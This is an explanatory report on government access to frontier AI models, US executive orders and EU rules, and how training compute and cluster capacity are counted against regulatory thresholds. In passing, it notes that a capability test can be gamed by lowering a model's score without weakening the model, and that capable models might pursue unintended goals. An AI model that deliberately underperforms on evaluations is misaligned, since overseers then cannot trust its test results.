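# Government Access to Frontier AI Models and Reporting Thresholds Based on Computing Power

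## What do governments want from the developers of the most capable AI models?

The world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from a small number of companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 the US federal government, several US states and the European Union have sought more information about these models and some control over them. They have asked developers to report their largest models, describe their training data and let government testers examine new models before release. In 2026 the US government also began to decide who else could use some of these models. Many of these duties apply only to models above a certain size, which lawmakers usually express as an amount of computation.

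### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that developers have reached. The frontier moves as models improve, and each law defines it differently.

Developers train a model by having computers process very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers step by step until its outputs improve. The learned numbers are called *model weights*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes them as parameters that scale the signals passing between the neurons of a neural network. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's consent. Nearly all the laws, bills and voluntary frameworks that CSIS compared therefore include measures against theft of the weights.

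*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Its unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. *FLOP/s*, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a *computing cluster*, a group of networked servers that can train one model together. FLOP are to FLOP/s as miles are to miles per hour. A cluster that sustained 10^20 FLOP/s would need a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 FLOP. Specialists sometimes confuse the two units, as CSIS does when it describes the FLOP totals in state bills as operations "per second".

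A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one at 10^26 FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". CSIS notes that US bills often add a test of computing cost or company revenue. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 contains no compute figure. Under that order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, sets a classified threshold of cyber capability.

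### Four separate demands

Public debate often runs together four demands that ask very different things of a developer.

The lightest demand is that companies tell the government when they have a large model or computing cluster, how they secure the model, and the results of its safety tests. Executive Order 14110, for example, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and on clusters with a capacity above 10^20 FLOP/s, until Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

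A government may demand that developers describe their training data or, in a stronger version, hand it over. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the United States, a House bill called the American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA information about a model's training, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Such information is much less than the training data itself.

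Early access lets officials test or use a model before its release. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 also directs security agencies to work with industry so that their staff can use the most advanced models (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

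The most intrusive demand is for a say in who else may use a model. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In the extreme case, a government would reserve a model for itself. The administration moved in that direction on 12 June, when it barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline to comply. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*).

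Part of the confusion comes from documents that combine several demands. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has one clause on government access for up to 30 days and, directly after it, another on choosing the "trusted partners" who get a model early. Both are voluntary for the developer. But a government can have early access without any control over customers. In May 2026, for example, some officials wanted first access to new models without the power to block their commercial release, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026).

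### Reasons and worries

Officials most often say they want access to models for warning of dangerous capabilities. A review before release gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive uses while few people can run it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that private testing organisations cannot do this job because they lack capacity and security clearances. The Congressional Research Service accepts that early review may catch some problems sooner, but notes that under a voluntary scheme a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risk.

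Cyber defence gives agencies a reason to use a model as well as inspect it. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the people who fix them, so it matters who gets it first. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain advanced defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

Officials who regard AI as a strategic asset also want to know what their national industry can do, including which companies can train a very large model and on which clusters. Biden's reporting rule rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. This interest in industrial capacity supports requiring developers to report their clusters and models, but it is a much weaker reason to give governments a say in who their customers are.

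One argument for disclosure to the government is public accountability, since companies otherwise check their own work. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But disclosure to a government agency informs the public only if the agency publishes something, and the US record on this is poor. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI, which the administration renamed CAISSI that autumn, has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

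There are four worries that weigh against these reasons. Developers worry about the burden on them, a large part of which is delay. Gold reports in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that an early draft of Trump's order had a 90-day review period, and that many AI companies wanted a shorter one because models develop so quickly. The final order sets a 30-day period.

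Reports and tests put trade secrets in government hands, where they could leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about model design, training data and safety test results. The answers would give the government better information but also increase the amount of sensitive material that could be stolen.

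Officials who choose which customers can use a model could favour some companies over others. In July 2026, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC report. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a transfer of power from the companies to the government. The anonymous claims alone would be weak evidence, but OpenAI had said publicly in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would go only to approved customers, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Officials could also favour the AI developers.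 CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, and some critics told AP they fear that officials will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others told AP that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic illustrates the worry about state power. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to remove its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which could in theory compel the company to hand over its technology. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was about how the military could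 use a model it already had, so it isn't direct evidence about early access. However, the NSA, which decides which models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409, is part of the Defense Department.

### How Claude Mythos Preview changed US policy

For more than a year after Trump returned to office, his administration treated AI regulation mainly as an obstacle to American industry. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 disrupted that position. Anthropic said it had used the model to identify thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system. In a technical post, Anthropic added that the model could also exploit such flaws when a user directed it to.

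These were the company's own findings, and outsiders could check few of them at first. More than 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so Anthropic withheld the details. It also withheld the model from general release and gave it to a limited group of partners through Project Glasswing, a $100 million coalition for cyber defence. Anthropic wanted to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

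The announcement gave the government an urgent, practical use for early access, because federal agencies run the same operating systems as everyone else and needed to know what the model could do to them. In April Vice President JD Vance told the heads of the leading AI companies that such models could enable attacks that local governments were unprepared for, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos throws White House AI strategy into ‘chaos’* (Gokmen, 2026). Officials also asked Anthropic to pause wider access for operators of critical digital infrastructure, which was in tension with the aim of equipping defenders first. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which developers would release models only after showing that they were safe.

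The White House then called off the signing of a first draft on 20 or 21 May (accounts differ), only hours before the ceremony, and Trump said that the order could have been a "blocker". Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, a law-firm commentary of 29 May, concluded that the administration's permissive attitude had survived Mythos. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 four days later, but Lee was partly right about the attitude, since the order's terms rule out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence. The order does not mention Mythos, but CSIS, Gold and Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, all link the change of policy to the model. The order's content fits that account, because a model's cyber capability, not its size, triggers early access. Within two weeks, the directive against Fable 5 and Mythos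 5 showed that the administration would also use compulsion.

The White House kept to voluntary arrangements in the autumn. On 29 September it announced another executive order and an accord with leading companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord relies largely on internal and external auditors. Meanwhile, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

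### Main events, October 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- May 2024: Leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which CSIS ranks among the lightest frameworks.
- June 2024: The European Union enacts the AI Act.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes S.B. 1047, a strict bill on frontier models.
- 20 January 2025: Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
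- September 2025: Newsom signs S.B. 53, a lighter law on transparency.
- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act on frontier models, and Trump signs an order against state AI laws.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview.
- May 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
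- 12 June 2026: The US government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, and Mythos 5 returns for a small group.
- August 2026: The White House finalises its voluntary testing framework but does not publish it.
- 29 September 2026: The White House announces the industry accord and a "super intelligence" order.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.
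- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- 10 November 2026: Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act.
- 3 December 2026: Officials and the accord's signatories agree on first deadlines, including external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

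## How are training compute and server capacity measured against a threshold?

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware that trained it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the AI Act, allow either method. Both methods use a short multiplication. Most of the disagreement is about which computation to count.

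### Counting from the model's design

For a typical large language model, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Nearly all of a model's parameters are its weights. A token is a word or part of a word, and it counts again each time the model trains on it. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

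The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model predicts the next token, the hardware multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error, takes about four operations per parameter: two to calculate the change and two to carry the error signal back to the previous layer.

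Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 with unusually full technical details, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but less than half the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in California's S.B. 53.

Because the formula multiplies model size by the amount of training data, a small model can use more training compute than a larger one. The European Commission also has a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. One of its example models has only 600 million parameters but exceeds this threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens. Another is six times as large but falls below the threshold because it trained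 on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, a developer should enter the number of active parameters, because the total would overstate the compute.

### Counting from the hardware

A developer can also multiply four facts about the training run:

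training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. They would pass the EU threshold in just under three days and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

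The weak point of this method is that outsiders rarely know a cluster's utilisation. At 50% utilisation, the same cluster would need 23 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and at 30% it would need 39 days.

Numerical precision can also cause errors. Chips can train models with shorter numbers, such as 8-bit ones, which are less exact but faster to process. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so switching a run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't reduce the count, although the run may finish in little more than half the time. The developer must use the chip's 8-bit speed in the hardware formula, or the result will be far too low.

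The two methods should give similar figures for the same run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, lists agreement between them as one way to verify a developer's figure. Chip and electricity records come from different parts of a company, or from an outside cloud provider, so a false figure would have to be consistent with all of them.

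The EU rules require a developer's compute estimate to be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. One reason for this margin is that the European Commission expects developers to make the estimate before the main training run starts. A developer that expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, could end up using 1.17 × 10^25, just over it, and still be within the margin. It must therefore keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if the total will cross the threshold.

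### What belongs in the total

The rules on what to count affect the total much more than a 30% error does. Every total includes pre-training, the long run that gives a model its general abilities. Developers then improve the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute and that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run.

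The EU count is much wider. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes fine-tuning and, although its guidelines do not name it, reinforcement learning, because both change the model's parameters. It also includes the compute used to generate *synthetic data*, which is training material written by another model or an earlier version of the same model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

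Generating synthetic training data can add a great deal of compute. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes six. But if a developer keeps one sample in ten, and the model that generates the data is as large as the one trained on it, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter for every token kept, more than three times as many as training on that token. Reinforcement learning has a similar pattern, since the model may generate many long attempts for each update. Erben and colleagues warn that such methods blur the boundary between training a model and running it, which makes "cumulative compute" harder to define.

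The EU exclusions are also substantial. Developers may leave out:

- evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model;
- experiments whose only product is knowledge for the researchers, including failed ones;
- the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs train a smaller one, a method known as *distillation*;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
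- synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- the repetition of calculations to save memory.

S.B. 53 has a much shorter rule. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, and its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The definition does not mention synthetic data, discarded runs or distillation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, points out that the law already applies once a developer begins training a model of this size. A company near the threshold must therefore decide in advance, with little guidance, how much of the compute it uses to generate data should count.

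Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a stricter count than either. Mainly, they argue that a developer should count all the resources it uses to develop a model, including those used for teacher models and abandoned branches of the project. Otherwise, they argue, companies will move work into whatever category the rules exempt. They make an exception for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the training data, so that the threshold does not discourage it. They also exempt models and datasets that others have released openly, because the compute used to make them is often impossible to trace. A regulator could still count anything the same developer had released in, for example, the previous six months, to stop it from releasing a half-finished model and then leaving that model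 out of its count.

| Activity | EU guidelines | S.B. 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted, unless solely for safety |
| Private synthetic data | Counted, with rejected samples | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Discarded experiments | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Training of a teacher model | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counted, unless openly available from others |
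| Evaluations | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counted, unless solely for safety |

Distillation is the hardest of these cases. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported development cost of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model from the same company that served as V3's teacher. But DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, which is why Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the two as one model. This weakens the example, because much of R1's compute was V3's own pre-training, which the reported cost already included.

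Under the EU guidelines, a small model that learned from a teacher model above 10^26 FLOP could stay below 10^25, because its developer counts only the small model's own training and the compute the teacher used to generate private data for it. If the developer also had to count all of the teacher's compute, every small, cheap model in a company's range would cross the threshold along with the largest one, even if it could do far less.

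Discarded experiments may matter even more in practice. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that the large companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best way to train. Counting all of it would make the total harder to manipulate, but a single experiment often informs several later models, so a developer would have to divide the experiment's compute among them. Casper and colleagues accept that such grey areas are unavoidable and propose that developers justify each estimate and exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can check. That seems more realistic than a complete list of rules, because training methods change quickly.

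### When someone else modifies the model

If a developer keeps training its own model, the EU adds the new compute to the old total. The European Commission treats another company that modifies the model as the provider of a new model only if the modification changes the model significantly. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too.

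A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the 10^25 FLOP threshold for a new systemic-risk model. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large. A company that cannot find or estimate the original model's training compute must instead use a third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. If Meta had kept Llama's figure secret and companies could not estimate it, the threshold for modifying the model would have been about a quarter as high.

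The one-third test also seems to leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold, but the second company would not normally become the modified model's provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still act, because the test is only indicative.

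California has no such fraction. S.B. 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use, which suggests that lightly modifying someone else's model does not bring a company under the law. Under the state's earlier bill, S.B. 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. For an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is 30 percent, close to the European third.

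### Measuring a cluster

A threshold for server capacity is based on how fast the machines could compute, whether or not anyone is training a model on them. The rescinded Executive Order 14110 set the best-known one, a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. It applied to machines in a single data centre with network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second.

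The test uses peak speed, so utilisation does not matter, and an owner can find how many chips reach the threshold by dividing 10^20 by the peak speed of one chip. At 16-bit precision, the answer is about 101,000 H100s. An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so about 50,500 are enough. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high again for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros, and at that speed about 25,000 would be enough. The order did not name a precision, so an owner of 70,000 H100s could reasonably have thought itself either well below the threshold or well above it. Precision makes no difference to the compute of a finished model, since every operation counts once, but a capacity rule is unclear unless it specifies one.

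The order included a network condition because a large number of chips is useful for training one model only if the chips can exchange results quickly. In a common arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works on its own share of the data and then combines its updates with those of the other groups. At 16-bit precision, one set of updates for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B is about 810 gigabytes. Sending that over a single connection of 100 gigabits per second would take more than a minute, so clusters use many fast connections in parallel. The order required only that machines be "transitively" connected, so if machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster.

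The co-location condition is easier to avoid. A company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites has more than 10^20 FLOP/s in total at 16-bit precision, but neither site reaches the threshold, however fast the link between them. (At 8-bit precision, each site would exceed it.) The company could then train one model across both sites, especially with methods that exchange updates less often. It would avoid the cluster rule but not a threshold based on the model's training compute, because a training run takes the same number of operations wherever the chips are. Removing the co-location condition would close this gap, but the rule would then have to define which distant machines count as one cluster. The order also did not specify whether several buildings on one campus count as a single data centre.

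The largest sites are now so far above 10^20 FLOP/s that these details do not affect them. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which is roughly seven times the threshold at 16-bit precision. The ambiguities matter for medium-sized clusters and for companies that spread their chips across several sites.

Peak speed is also an incomplete measure of how well a cluster can run a finished model, which depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a listing from December 2026, includes an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A government would need more than a figure in FLOP/s to know how many copies of a model a company could run.

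### How many models are above each line?

The most detailed public count comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which has identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It believes that another 22 are below that threshold but cannot confidently rule them out. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be above or below California's threshold of 10^26.

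This list ends in mid-2025, so it omits later models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A later summary from Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. That brings the number of models with public estimates above 10^26 FLOP to three, though the true number is almost certainly higher. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. The projection depends on assumptions about investment and counts each large training run once, excluding the variants developers make from it.

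The count is uncertain because the leading companies no longer publish the figures that either formula needs. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and for eight models it judges only that they probably exceed 10^25 FLOP, without giving a number. It estimated the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic's remark that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

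When even a model's cost is unknown, Epoch AI often infers a language model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. Its researchers checked this method on models whose compute they knew, leaving each one out of the data in turn, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. An average error would also be enough to move GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, past 10^26. Epoch does not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering and so may score higher than their training compute alone would predict.

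Developers have the records to measure training compute much more accurately, and regulators can ask for them. But an outsider who suspects that a company has failed to report a model near the threshold usually cannot show it from public information.

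## Does training compute pick out the models that pose the greatest risk?

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes an indirect link between training compute and risk. More compute reduces a model's *loss*, the error in its predictions, regularly enough that researchers can describe the relationship with formulas called *scaling laws*. A model with lower loss can usually do more. More capable models are more dangerous if someone misuses them or if they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and more people come to depend on them. None of these steps is exact, so Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, though they still consider it the best tool for deciding which models to examine first.

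### The case for a first filter

A developer can work out its training compute cheaply and can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A cloud provider can check the figure against its records without seeing the model's design. The figure is also hard to manipulate, because a developer that uses less compute to stay below a threshold will normally get a weaker model. With a capability test, the developer may be able to lower the model's score without making the model weaker.

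Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at an optimistic rental price, renting chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, says this exemption for smaller developers is good for competition.

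*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes much the same case and adds that abilities can appear abruptly as models grow. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, but scores jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps only reflect all-or-nothing scoring. The article argues that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. If dangerous abilities can appear suddenly, regulators have a reason to examine most closely the models that are larger than any before them.

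The argument supports only modest consequences for crossing the threshold. Heim and Koessler would require developers to notify the government, test the model, assess its risks and take some precautions, such as protecting the weights. Which safeguards stay would then depend on the test results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reaches a similar position by considering the consequences of a mistake. If a registration rule covers a harmless model, a company does some unnecessary paperwork. A rule that stops companies from deploying certain models requires weighing costs and benefits much more carefully.

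### Do bigger models pose more risk?

The best-known critique, Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, who then headed the research arm of the language model developer Cohere, shows that small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Hooker attributes much of the improvement in small models to better data and training methods.

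Her comparison is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because it sorts models by parameter count, not training compute. It also covers a wide range of open models, while a threshold only has to separate the few at the top from the rest. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, points out that the frontier language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. Compute can be a fair guide to which few models are the most capable at a given time, even if it is a poor way to rank models from different years.

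Hooker's objection to the specific thresholds is harder to answer. None of the policies included a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. When she wrote, no released model met the US threshold, and the harms that researchers had linked to model size, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised data, already increased with scale in models far below either threshold. She also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can know where to set the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that no research finding supports 10^26 FLOP in particular. Supporters of California's S.B. 1047 mostly defended that figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

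Heim and Koessler accept the uncertainty but see it as a reason for precaution. In their view, governments examine the largest models because those models might be dangerous, and should raise the threshold if they turn out not to be. That is a reasonable defence of reporting and testing. It also means that the 10^26 FLOP threshold is an administrative choice about how many models to examine, and officials should not treat a model just below it as safe.

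### How better algorithms erode a fixed threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. The time until a developer needs only a tenth of the original compute is:

years = log(10) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

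If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, it drops from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about two and a half years. That tenfold drop takes about 2.1 years at a factor of 3 and about 1.3 years at a factor of 6. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 a little over three years before December 2026. Over that period, even the slowest of these rates would reduce 10^26 FLOP to about 6 × 10^24, which is also below the EU threshold, and the fastest would reduce it to about 4 × 10^23.

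The true rate is uncertain. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers on it, and researchers disagree about which measure of performance to use.

How much this erosion matters depends on the law's purpose. A fixed threshold will usually still cover the newest and most capable models, because the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. But it fails within a few years if the aim is to track every model with a particular dangerous ability. The EU AI Act leans towards covering the newest models, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

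Efficiency gains also leave regulators unsure whether to raise or lower the threshold. Lowering it would keep the same abilities in scope, but raising it would exempt the growing number of small developers who can reach those abilities. Cheaper chips increase the number of developers without changing what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do. Heim and Koessler therefore criticise the EU AI Act for listing "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to change its threshold without explaining why.

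Some researchers would adjust for gains in efficiency by measuring *effective compute*, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A threshold might then be 10^25 FLOP "at 2023 efficiency". Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now, because the measurement depends on the choice of performance test and checking it could require access to companies' secrets.

### Capability that training compute does not show

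Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, do better on many tasks the longer they work on an answer. Part of their capability therefore comes from *inference compute*, the computation a model uses when it runs. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini "almost certainly" fell outside S.B. 1047's definition of a covered model. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects a few months later. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares laws that use training-compute thresholds, finds that none of them ties a duty to inference.

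Extra inference compute can make up for only so much missing training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model at GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because the gains level off until researchers find better methods. But it also reproduces results in which inference compute rose 10,000-fold without the gains levelling off. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would create a new problem, because the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

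Fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training pose a similar problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that current methods can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 30 times would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like an unimproved one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer, which would cover only part of that range.

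In 2024 Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because later training added little compute. That advice has become harder to defend: a year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that industry observers put later training at 10% to 20% of a model's total training compute and that many expected the share to rise.

A company's newest flagship model need not be the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI says that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, which it estimates at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both estimates are right, OpenAI's main model of 2025 was below 10^26 FLOP, though a threshold of 10^25 could still have covered it. Governments also lose some warning when progress comes from sources other than larger training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that while developers relied on ever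 larger runs, regulators could track purchases of chips and energy to see who was scaling up, and could roughly predict how capable the resulting models would be.

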